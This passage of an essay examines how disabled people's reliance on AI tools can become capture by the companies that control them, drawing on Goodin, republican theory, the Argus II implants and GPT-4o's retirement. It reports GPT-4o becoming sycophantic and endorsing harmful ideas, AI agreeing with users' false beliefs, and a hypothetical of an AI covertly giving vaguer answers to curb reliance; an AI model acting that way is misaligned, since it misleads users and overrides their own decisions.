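The doubt also concerns the product, so it applies equally to everyone who uses it. A regulator who believed programmers when they said they were satisfied with a chatbot, but not autistic people who said the same about it, would repeat the mistake Barnes identified.

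To investigate this doubt, researchers could randomly give people versions of an AI trained with or without user ratings, then compare people's satisfaction against other measures of how well they are doing. They could also adapt Christman's test by telling users how the company trained the product. Suppose Peter learns that the company adjusted the AI to keep him asking it questions. If he feels used and wants to stop, his earlier approval was a poor guide. If he understands what the company did and still prefers to live this way, critics need some other reason to discount his approval.

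## When reliance becomes capture

Peter might find out how the company trained his AI and decide to stop using it. If he can cancel his subscription and go back to making his own decisions, the company never had much power over him. A company has much more power over a woman who speaks through its software, even if she has never felt used, because she can't cancel without losing her means of speaking.

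Capture here means reliance on another party that sets the terms, that the user cannot refuse, correct or leave without unbearable hardship, and that can use this position for its own ends. The terms include the price, what the tool will do, what it records and how long it stays available. Refusing means turning down a change, correcting means getting a mistake or an unfair rule fixed, and leaving means meeting the need another way. The party need not have misused its position, so a company can capture people it has always treated well.

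### Heavy use, addiction, manipulation and lock-in

People can rely heavily on a tool without being captured. Sharma and colleagues graded conversations with an AI for signs of dependency. At the lowest level, AI is one resource among many and the user functions normally without it. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without AI, is distressed when it is unavailable and takes many problems to it. An engineer with ADHD might reach the moderate level with a planning program he wrote and runs on his own computer. The scale measures how much he would lose without the program, but capture also depends on whether anyone else could take it away or change it.

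Addiction concerns a person's control over their own desires. Spurrett, in *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, uses the cigarette as an example of a technology that harms its users, because refinements to it have made nicotine more harmful to consume. A smoker can be addicted without depending on any one company, since many sell cigarettes, and someone who grows their own tobacco can be addicted without having a supplier. The woman who speaks through software doesn't crave it, but she may still be captured.

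Manipulation influences people by bypassing or distorting their judgement. A salesman can manipulate a stranger he never sees again. Captured people, by contrast, may understand their situation perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it.

Ordinary market lock-in is the closest of these to capture. Someone who has bought a lot of apps for one kind of phone will lose them by switching to another, which gives the phone's maker some power over prices. But most people could bear this loss. Lock-in becomes capture when leaving would put an important need at risk, and this depends on the person as well as the product. A rich man may be able to afford a replacement that a poorer man with the same disability can't. The line between the two isn't sharp, and people will disagree about which losses are bearable.

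### Goodin's conditions for an exploitable dependency

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended the welfare state in the 1980s, when its critics were blaming it for making people dependent. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, quotes Goodin's reply that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation". On this view, dependence is dangerous when it lets someone take unfair advantage, which becomes possible under four conditions:

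1. The parties have unequal power.
2. The weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies in order to protect a vital interest.
3. The weaker party can't get it anywhere else.
4. The stronger party has discretion over whether to supply it.

*Vulnerability and Pediatric Pain* applies Goodin's work to newborns in intensive care. Doctors can give a baby sucrose to ease the pain of a heel prick. Researchers have continued to run trials in which some babies get a placebo, even after experts no longer seriously doubted that sucrose was better. The babies need pain relief, can't get it elsewhere and can't refuse to take part.

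Because exploitation requires all four conditions, removing any one of them should prevent it. In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, Goodin pointed out that people who praised self-reliance were really recommending reliance on families. A father can decide each month whether to help his unemployed son, but an official must pay a benefit to anyone legally entitled to it. The son needs the money equally badly either way. Goodin thought depending on the father was more objectionable because the father has discretion and the official need not have any.

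This argument fits the disability critique of independence well because it makes dependence safer without making anyone need less. But it is a little optimistic about officials, who often have to judge whether a person qualifies, and governments can also change the law.

The third condition also needs care, because someone may be able to choose between suppliers who all impose the same terms. Cockburn describes a similar worry about work, which some political theorists call structural dependence. A worker can leave any one employer but still has to find another, because employers as a group control access to the tools and premises people need to earn a living. Having three AI companies to choose from does not make a user much freer if all three refuse the same request.

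### Freedom as non-domination

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the US party, gives a reason to object to such power even when nobody uses it. It defines freedom as non-domination, where domination means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's life at will. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he pleases all day, but only as long as his master lets him.

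De Wispelaere and Casassas apply this idea to disability in *A Life of One's Own*. They argue that people subject to such power often have to win the favour of whoever holds it. For example, a care-home resident who needs the manager's permission to stay up late may avoid complaining about the food, even if the manager has never refused permission.

Only arbitrary interference counts as domination on this view. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to consider the interests the other person would claim as their own. De Wispelaere and Casassas distinguish domination by private individuals and groups (*dominium*) from domination by the state (*imperium*). Disabled people face both, for instance from employers who assume they will be less productive and officials who interfere in their lives. Even laws meant to protect them can leave them at the mercy of the state.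 Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people first had to show that the law covered them, and courts interpreted its categories so narrowly that many failed.

Critics may object that a company which stops selling a product isn't interfering with anyone. When a baker retires, customers lose an option, but the baker hasn't dominated them. De Wispelaere and Casassas treat lacking an option as unfortunate and having someone else close it off as a wrong, but this distinction doesn't settle how to judge a company that withdraws its own product. Goodin's conditions help separate the two cases, because the baker's customers can buy bread elsewhere, while the woman who speaks through software may have no alternative.

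People who need help can be safe from domination if rules constrain those who help them. A woman with an enforceable right to personal assistance, for example, can need help all day without being at anyone's mercy. Valuing non-domination therefore need not bring back the ideal of self-sufficiency, even though a hermit who needs nobody is hard to dominate.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, finds a particularly complete form of this power in AI companions. The provider can determine how a companion responds, change those responses without the companion being able to resist, and end its existence. No outsider has all three powers over a human friend. An employer, for example, can influence how someone behaves at work but can't rewrite their personality.

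In February 2023, the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its Replika companions, and users described companions they had known for months or years as cold and distant. They could complain to the companion, but Luka had made the decision, and the companion couldn't be held accountable for it. Lange argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, to design products that encourage the trust and commitment of a personal relationship while the provider keeps the power to make such changes. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI has feelings or whether a particular update improves it. However, a company needs that power if a companion starts encouraging users to harm themselves. Lange concludes that constraints have to come from outside the relationship, since nothing inside it can hold the provider to account.

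### Hostile scaffolding

A company could have great power over its users and still serve them well. *Hostile Scaffolding*, by Timms and Spurrett, is about tools that work against their users. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. For example, a monthly wall planner lets someone see at a glance which days are free, while checking a bag of loose notes would take much longer. The planner is benign because it serves its user's interests. Scaffolding is hostile if it undermines the user's interests and serves someone else's.

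Timms and Spurrett argue that electronic gambling machines, and the systems casinos use to manage them, are hostile because the casino profits from what they do to the gambler. A calendar that wastes its user's time isn't hostile if nobody gains from the wasted time.

They point out that being able to benefit from a support also makes people vulnerable to one that works against them. Male fireflies find mates by responding to flashes of light. Females of one group of species imitate the flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. Someone who follows a daily plan from an AI can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose restaurants pay the company that runs the AI to have it schedule users' lunches there. If the lunches are convenient and cheap, the user may lose nothing. If the user keeps spending more than they can afford, the lunch planning works against them, even if the AI still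 helps with the rest of the day.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that such exploitation is unlikely to be a serious problem. People share many of the resources they think with, which helps keep those resources reliable, and exploiting others in this way would seldom be worth the effort. His argument is convincing for a street map, because thousands of people would notice a wrong road. It is less convincing for a chatbot that answers each user privately, since users can't easily compare answers. A company can also change its chatbot's answers to millions of people at little cost. So hostile scaffolding is possible with AI, though this doesn't show how common it is.

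Deciding whether a support is hostile means deciding what is in someone's interests. Timms and Spurrett allow that a person may not recognise their own interests, which could let critics dismiss a contented disabled user in the way Elizabeth Barnes warned against. They also suggest a simpler test, which is whether the tool helps the person succeed at the task. This leaves less room for prejudice, but it can miss losses like that of the autistic person who came to feel that nobody was hearing from them any more, even though ChatGPT succeeded at writing their polite emails.

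Hostile scaffolding and capture can occur separately. A tourist who loses money on a gambling machine encounters hostile scaffolding but can go home, while a company with complete control over a support has captured its users even if it runs the support well. People are worst off when the two coincide, because they can see that the support is working against them and still can't give it up.

### Five kinds of support compared

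The table applies Goodin's conditions to five kinds of support. A closed AI assistant runs on its provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that people can download the model and run it themselves.

| Support | Unequal power? | Vital need? | Single supplier? | Discretion over supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White cane** | Hardly, once the user owns the cane | Often, for getting about safely | No | No |
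| **Directed personal assistant** | The user directs the assistant, but a public funder may control the budget | Yes, for someone who can't get up or eat without help | Usually not for assistants, but often for funding | The assistant can resign, and the funder may be able to cut hours |
| **Retinal implant** | Yes | For users who rely on it to get about | Yes, if only the maker can supply parts and software | Yes |
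| **Closed AI assistant** | Yes | Depends on the user | Partly, since rivals may not be able to replace it | Yes, within the law and the contract |
| **Open-weight model run at home** | Little, once the user has a copy | Depends on the user | No, for the copy the user has | Not by the developer, but perhaps by whoever maintains the computer |

A blind man may depend on his cane as heavily as anyone depends on an implant or an AI, but the cane's maker can't exploit that dependence. He can buy another cane elsewhere, and the maker can't alter the one he has.

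In personal assistance, the greater danger usually comes from the funder. If an assistant resigns, the disabled person may have a terrible morning but can advertise for another. If the council cuts the budget, hiring someone else won't help. An enforceable right to funding therefore protects the person more than the assistant's promise of loyalty would.

A less obvious weakness of an open-weight model is that many people would need someone to set it up and repair it. If a woman's brother is the only person who can do this for her, she may have traded dependence on a company for the dependence on relatives that Goodin thought was worse. She might trust her brother more, but she would have to stay on good terms with him.

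One user of a closed assistant can be captured while another is not. Someone who needs help from it to organise medication is captured if no other product or person could take over. A student who asks it for recipes is not, because no vital need is at stake.

Switching AI providers can be hard even when there are many to choose from. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) draws on the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that one party's power over another grows with the other's dependence and shrinks with the other's alternatives. If an AI remembers someone's commitments and preferences, and they can't take this record to another provider, they lose more by leaving the longer they stay. Switching might take five minutes in the first week, but after three years the person may have to explain all of those commitments and preferences again. If they have also lost the skill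 of planning alone, they will find it harder to manage in the meantime.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small wearable processor, which converted them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light, which were far from normal sight but could help them find a doorway or the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. The device cost about $150,000, excluding surgery.

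In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* on the users of Second Sight's Argus II. More than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant that might help people with more kinds of blindness. In March 2020, short of money, it laid off most of its staff.

One user, Ross Doerr, learned of the layoffs when he phoned to ask about an upgrade he was expecting. Later he had attacks of vertigo, and his doctors wanted an MRI scan, which can be dangerous for someone with an implant. He couldn't get the help he needed from the company, so he had a different kind of scan. Another user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision when his processor broke in late 2020. The company couldn't help him, but he got a replacement through doctors and other users.

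These users were captured even while the company was doing well. Nobody else sold a compatible processor, and switching to a different implant, if a suitable one existed, would have meant another operation. Some users got little benefit from the device and had stopped wearing the glasses. They no longer depended on it to see, but they still had electronics in their eyes and might need the maker's advice before a scan.

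When Second Sight dropped the Argus II in favour of a more promising product, it used its discretion for its own ends. The 2020 layoffs are harder to describe that way, because a company that can't pay its staff gains nothing from a customer's broken processor and has lost most of the power that made it dangerous. A legal ban on exploiting vulnerable people would not have helped Perk. He needed spare parts and repair information from someone who would still be there after the company failed.

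A blind woman could reasonably accept the implant if she thought some artificial sight was worth the risk of losing it again. But she could weigh that risk only if somebody told her about it, and she would also need to know what would happen to the device, since she couldn't easily have it removed.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI reversed it within days and admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic".

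On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, many with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. In September, it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic they were. Most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would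 find the loss frustrating.

Only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, far more than used the Argus II. If the figure includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share was higher among those who could. The figure also doesn't measure how much the people who chose GPT-4o needed it.

OpenAI's notice did not immediately change the API, which lets programmers use the company's models in their own software. On 17 February, however, OpenAI also removed the API version that had been updated to match GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu notes that a fixed version from November 2024 was still available. Someone with technical skill could therefore keep using a model related to the one they had lost, but most ChatGPT users would have needed help.

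### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, so the posts concern GPT-4o's first removal, not its final retirement. About 13 percent showed instrumental dependency, meaning the person had built GPT-4o into their work or other tasks. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27 percent showed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6 percent showed both.

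These posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from the percentages how many people felt either way. Nearly three-fifths of the posts didn't fit any of the researchers' categories. People who depended on the model for dull practical tasks may also have been less likely to post about it than people who were grieving.

Lai found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 51.6 percent did. Posts about losing a choice were not significantly more likely to describe a lost friend. This suggests that people objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to losing the model. But Lai measured these themes by searching for words, and someone who writes "forced" may be more inclined to write about rights.

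*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025) focuses on disabled users. Duchesne and Xu analysed responses from 645 people in December 2025, before OpenAI announced the model's retirement. Current GPT-4o users rated their functioning and wellbeing on a ten-point scale for the period before they started using the model and for the period when they had stable access to it. Those with a disability or health condition reported an average gain of 4.14 points, compared with 3.10 for those without. Of the users with conditions, 90 percent had looked for a replacement to meet their accessibility needs, and about 95 percent of those who looked had found nothing adequate.

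These figures can't establish how much GPT-4o helped disabled people in general. Duchesne and Xu recruited from the #keep4o hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so people who had happily switched models were unlikely to take part. Respondents had to remember how they felt before using the model, and they knew their answers would support a campaign. Duchesne and Xu belong to that campaign and say so openly. Disabled users may also have started with lower scores, which would have left them more room to improve.

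Duchesne and Xu compare the link between reliance and improvement to the effect of antidepressants. The comparison is unsound because antidepressant trials randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo. In the survey, people who had improved more may have come to rely on GPT-4o more, or called it more essential out of gratitude.

The survey also covered the period after August 2025, when access became unreliable. Users with conditions reported losing 4.1 points, roughly what they had gained. Users without conditions reported gaining 3.0 points and then losing 3.8. If these memories are accurate, relying on GPT-4o left some people worse off than before they started using it. Anger at OpenAI may also have lowered the reported scores.

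Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11 percent mentioned personalised support or a history of working together, and most of these also mentioned trust or the relationship, which suggests that many people didn't separate the useful assistant from the companion.

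Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent for access to the model, and barely 1 percent for compensation or other specific redress. An AI model categorized the posts, and Wu had not finished checking its reliability, so small differences between the figures mean little.

### Whether users lost an aid or were already captured

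These events support two readings. On the first, OpenAI took away an aid from people who depended on it and had no way to challenge the decision. On the second, GPT-4o's flattery had captured people, and OpenAI was right to remove the model.

The first reading is most convincing for people who used the model for practical tasks and couldn't find a substitute. Of 78 autistic users in Duchesne and Xu's survey, 90 percent said that GPT-4o acted as a "cognitive bridge" whose predictable patterns helped them process information. The question offered only two positive answers, both strong, so the result probably exaggerates the benefit. But someone who relies on predictability could lose a great deal when a company replaces a model with one that does better on tests.

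But OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, and users already knew from the first removal that the model might not last. They could also try newer models from OpenAI or its competitors. For most people that was surely enough. Users weren't entirely powerless either, since OpenAI had reversed its decision once after people protested. A republican would answer that the company restored the model as a favour and could withdraw it again, as it later did.

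The second reading starts from the fact that attachment makes it harder to leave. One user in Lai's study wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Someone who believes this can't move Rui to another company, whatever chatbots it offers. Attachment can therefore leave that person with only one supplier, even in a competitive market. If that supplier also trained the model to win users' approval, it helped create the attachment that gave it this power. OpenAI itself listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. As Kirk and colleagues' trial suggested, such an attachment need not mean the user benefits.

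Attachment by itself isn't capture. A widow may be deeply attached to her house without anyone having power over her. OpenAI did have power over GPT-4o's users and could profit from their subscriptions. Yet it withdrew the model they were asking to pay for, which is odd if it was exploiting their attachment. Perhaps these users brought in too little money to matter, or OpenAI was more worried about harm to them or to its reputation.

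If people who favour the second reading treated every complaint about the retirement as a symptom of unhealthy attachment, they would repeat the circular reasoning that Elizabeth Barnes criticised. They need evidence other than how upset people were. Researchers could have followed users with and without disabilities for several months after the retirement. The second reading would gain support if most of them slept better and saw more of their friends, and the first would gain support if disabled users were still struggling with tasks that GPT-4o had helped them do. Lai, Wu, and Duchesne and Xu did not follow the same people through the retirement.

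The readings are compatible, and each is probably right about some people. The same model could help a woman organise her medication and flatter her about her poetry. In both cases OpenAI set the terms, and people who couldn't leave without unbearable hardship were captured before it announced the model's retirement. OpenAI may still have been right to retire a model that flattered people, even if those who depended on it deserved more time, help with the change and someone to appeal to.

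### Bankruptcy and government orders

Users can also lose control when a company changes hands. A bankrupt company whose users talked to AI characters may hold years of their private conversations, which a buyer may want as much as the software.

A user who had confided in a character wouldn't have chosen the buyer, and might have trusted the old company for reasons that didn't apply to the new one. Leaving the service wouldn't necessarily stop the sale of what the user had already written. Some users of the chatbot might prefer that no one take over the company's role, unlike Second Sight's users, who needed a successor.

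A government can also end access to a model that its developer would like to keep selling. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how customers lost access to some of Anthropic's models because of export controls. Businesses that used the models through different cloud companies all lost them at once, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, the single supplier behind those companies' offerings. The paper adds that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. A disabled person in another country may therefore depend on a foreign government as well as a foreign company, and have no vote in choosing either.

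### Notice and portability

The easiest remedy is advance notice. Wu points out that when software engineers remove an API that other programs depend on, they customarily give timely warnings and information about alternatives. People who use a model as an aid could get the same. Two weeks may be enough to learn a new menu, but someone who has spent a year working out instructions that suit their disability might need several months.

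Advance notice of a withdrawal helps only people who can switch to an alternative. A year's warning would have been little use to an Argus II user if nobody else could supply a processor. A long notice period can also conflict with safety, since a company that discovers a model is encouraging suicide should not have to wait six months to withdraw it.

Portability, the ability to take one's data to another provider, deals with this more directly by making it easier to leave. An AI user could export their saved preferences, routines and past conversations for another company's model to read. This would remove much of the disadvantage described in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships*. But the exported data wouldn't carry over the model's manner, so portability would help more with replacing a planner than with replacing Rui's companion.

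Portable records have risks too. Someone's conversations with an AI may include their diagnosis and their friends' secrets, and a portable file is easy to steal. A controlling partner or guardian could demand a copy. Disabled people who need help with their accounts would be especially exposed, because the person who helps them export the file can read it.

### Continuity duties

A continuity duty would require a provider to keep supporting people who depend on its product, at least until they have a workable replacement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a reason for one. A developer might unintentionally lead people to depend on an assistant for essential needs and then discontinue it, without facing any comparable loss. The paper argues that developers should exercise care towards these users, and that the considerations behind some professional duties plausibly apply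 to developers too. A doctor who closes a practice, for example, is expected to help patients find another one.

Someone would have to decide who qualifies. If providers had to support only disabled users, those users might have to prove their disability to a technology company, which would repeat the problem De Wispelaere and Casassas identify in the Americans with Disabilities Act. If anyone could qualify by claiming to depend on a model, a company might never be able to retire one. A compromise would be to ask what people use the model for and whether they have tried a replacement, without asking for a diagnosis.

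The duty would also cost money, since old models take up computers and staff that could serve more people. Large companies can probably afford this for a while. A small one might decide not to make the product at all, which would hurt people with rare conditions. A company that had run out of money couldn't fulfil the duty either. To protect people like Doerr and Perk, a maker would have to set aside funds in advance, or deposit its designs and software with a third party that could release them if the company failed. Regulators could require this before a surgeon implants a device.

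The hardest problem is what to do about a model that some people need and that harms others. In a follow-up to Duchesne and Xu's survey, 94 percent of the 108 people who answered the question said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use. Adults can accept many risks to themselves, so a waiver deserves serious consideration. But it wouldn't protect other people whom a user might harm after a model encouraged a delusion. It is also least reliable when the model has already distorted the signer's judgement.

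A company could instead keep the old model running with extra safeguards. OpenAI in effect tried this when it moved sensitive conversations to other models, and many users in the survey experienced the change as another loss. Among those with conditions, 55.1 percent said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of it, compared with 35.2 percent of those without. Respondents were not neutral about the policy, and GPT-4o might have done harm in some of those conversations. Still, a safeguard that interrupts distressed people will often interrupt people who are using the model to cope with their distress.

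### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never take the model away from users who have a working copy. Two-thirds of the current GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's survey wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. Fewer than 4 percent of the demands in Wu's study concerned long-term preservation or independent use, so the wider movement either cared less about getting the weights or thought it unrealistic.

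The drawback is that the developer can't withdraw or correct a model after publishing it. If the model helps people make weapons or encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, every copy will go on doing so. Many users also lack the equipment and skill to run a large model, but they could pay a small company to run it for them. If several companies offered the same model, these users could switch between them without losing its familiar manner, so they wouldn't depend on a single supplier.

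Open weights are a better answer if GPT-4o's retirement is read as the loss of a stable aid than if it is read as the loss of a flattering model. A person who needs a stable aid could keep it for as long as their computer works. A person attached to a flattering model would still have the flattery, which could still harm them, though no company could use it to raise the price.

The case for openness is stronger for aids that few people could misuse. Publishing the design of the Argus II's processor would have created little danger, and it would have let Perk pay any competent engineer to repair his.

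## How current AI rules define unhealthy reliance

Advance notice, portable records and open weights would limit what a company can do to people who depend on its AI. The best-known norms on AI reliance deal more with how attached users are to a chatbot, how upset they get without it, and how well they would cope if it were gone. Anthropic and OpenAI have written norms for their own models, and Sharma and colleagues have built a scale for rating people's dependence. Lawmakers in Europe, California and China have taken up some of the same problems.

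### Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. The company uses this document in training, so its content directly shapes what Claude does (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it excessively when that isn't in their genuine interest, and defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection".

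One example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. Claude can simply write the code, unless the person has said they want to improve their own skills. The other example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

The coding example fits the disability critique well, because whether a lost skill matters depends on what the user wants to be able to do, and nobody has to prove a disability to get help. The emotional support example is more protective, since Claude may bring up other people even if the user hasn't asked about them. That could irritate someone who prefers a machine because they are tired of being grateful to human helpers. But Claude still gives the support, so the harm to that person is small.

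Claude usually has to guess what a user would endorse, often from a few messages. Askell and Carlsmith also let it act on a reasonable inference that someone's dependence isn't in their interest. A model trained on what people have written could easily pick up the common assumption that needing help is unhealthy, and so conclude too readily that a user's dependence is bad for them. Anthropic tries to prevent such mistakes by telling Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and not to moralise. For example, it would rather not teach Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions. Claude might learn from this rule to protect itself instead of helping the person, who may already have waited a year for a therapist.

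The test concerns how Claude treats people in conversation, so it offers little protection against Anthropic's own decisions. A user could endorse their reliance on Claude after careful thought and still lose the model if Anthropic withdraws it. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company admits that Claude may not always live up to it.

### OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance

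In October 2025, OpenAI described a taxonomy that distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from worrying emotional reliance. Its main example of worrying reliance was an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

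"At the expense of" is the most important part of this definition because it requires some harm besides the reliance itself, which is what critics of premise 2 have asked for. A father who ignores his children to talk to a chatbot has a problem on this measure. A blind man who has ChatGPT read his post every day doesn't, nor does an engineer who needs it to plan his work, because neither is neglecting anything.

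This definition is harder to apply to people who have little else in their lives. If a housebound woman talks only to ChatGPT, her attachment is exclusive, but the chatbot may not have replaced anyone. The conversation might look the same whether she gave up her friends for the chatbot or lost them when she became too ill to go out.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support. The update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. This figure measures how well the model follows OpenAI's policy rather than whether people were better off afterwards. The policy itself is open to dispute, because clinicians who assessed the model's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the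 time, compared with the 50 percent expected if two people answered yes or no at random.

### OpenAI's rules on real-world ties and human agency

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, included a section on respecting users' real-world ties. It discouraged language that might isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they thought of it as a companion. Like the taxonomy, this rule concerned emotional reliance, so it didn't imply that people should avoid using AI to plan their days or write their emails.

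A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Like "independence", "act for themselves" could mean acting without help or acting on one's own decisions. On the first reading, a model might teach a man with ADHD to write his own schedule when he only wanted a schedule. On the second, the model should write the schedule and make it easy for him to change.

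A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the second meaning. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond if given more information or time to think. For example, it can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

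This is a useful correction to Anthropic's test, which depends on what a person *would* endorse. Suppose Claude predicts that Peter, who asks an AI about nearly everything, would disapprove of this habit if he thought about it. If Claude then gives him vaguer answers to make him rely on it less, it overrules him on the basis of a guess. It would do better to tell him its concern and let him decide. Anthropic's own rules on honesty and autonomy also support this approach, so in practice the two companies' models might treat Peter much alike.

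Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Disability would supply some difficult ones. For instance, an autistic employee might ask an AI every day for a year to make her blunt emails polite, and say both that writing the polite versions herself exhausts her and that she no longer recognises her own voice. Encouraging her to write them alone would give her more agency over her voice but less over how she spends her energy.

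The new version also covers how the model should use context such as memories of earlier conversations. This could let disabled users explain once that they need step-by-step instructions and not have to justify it again, but they would have to let the company keep that information.

One of OpenAI's commitments does concern the company's own interests. *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. If OpenAI keeps to this, its models won't be hostile scaffolding. But this is a statement of intentions by the party with the power, and a user who suspects OpenAI of breaking it can't easily check.

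### How Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude might leave people with less power over their lives. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that:

1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. their value judgements aren't true to their own values;
3. their actions don't fit those values.

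They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about wildlife than they really do. Or it might draft a public comment for the person that misstates their view. In the last case, the person could still have written the comment themselves, so they are disempowered without having lost any ability.

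Losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Sharma and colleagues therefore reject the premise that it is always harmful to be able to do less without help. A woman who can't plan a day without AI isn't disempowered if she understands her situation and the plan reflects what she cares about. Deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself either.

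This definition is close to the Independent Living movement's idea of independence, but it leaves out people's circumstances. Sharma and colleagues write that even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of his situation. By the same reasoning, a user whose supplier could cut her off tomorrow counts as fully empowered, provided she knows this and acts on her own values. Oshana would object that she lacks real power over her life, and a supporter of the social model would add that people are disabled mostly by their circumstances. Sharma and colleagues chose the narrower concept partly because they could examine only single conversations, and they recommend that others study how AI narrows people's choices.

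### What they found in 1.5 million conversations

The researchers used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower patients because the doctor controls their prescriptions and much of what they know about their health. Whether the patients are actually disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that control.

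Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the AI had agreed too eagerly with something the user already believed, such as that their relatives were spying on them. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the chatbot.

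About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. A rule limiting how much people use AI would therefore target the wrong thing, since a programmer can use it all day with little risk of disempowerment.

The ratings could be misleading for some disabled users. One sign of potentially distorted action was that people accepted complete scripts for personal messages and sent them unchanged. This is often a reasonable worry, and some users later told Claude "it wasn't me". But people who type very slowly may also accept a message that is exactly right, or one that isn't quite what they meant, and you can't tell from a transcript whether the message matched what they wanted to say.

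Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement when Claude rates someone's dependence severe and a human would have rated it moderate.

### A dependence scale applied to wheelchair users

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, the user's vulnerability, and reliance and dependency. The table lists the ratings on the reliance scale beside examples of wheelchair users who would get the same ratings.

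| Level | The AI user | A comparable wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Has many resources besides AI and functions normally without it | Borrows a wheelchair for a long day at a museum |
| **Mild** | Checks the AI habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still functions | Can walk, but likes to have the wheelchair nearby |
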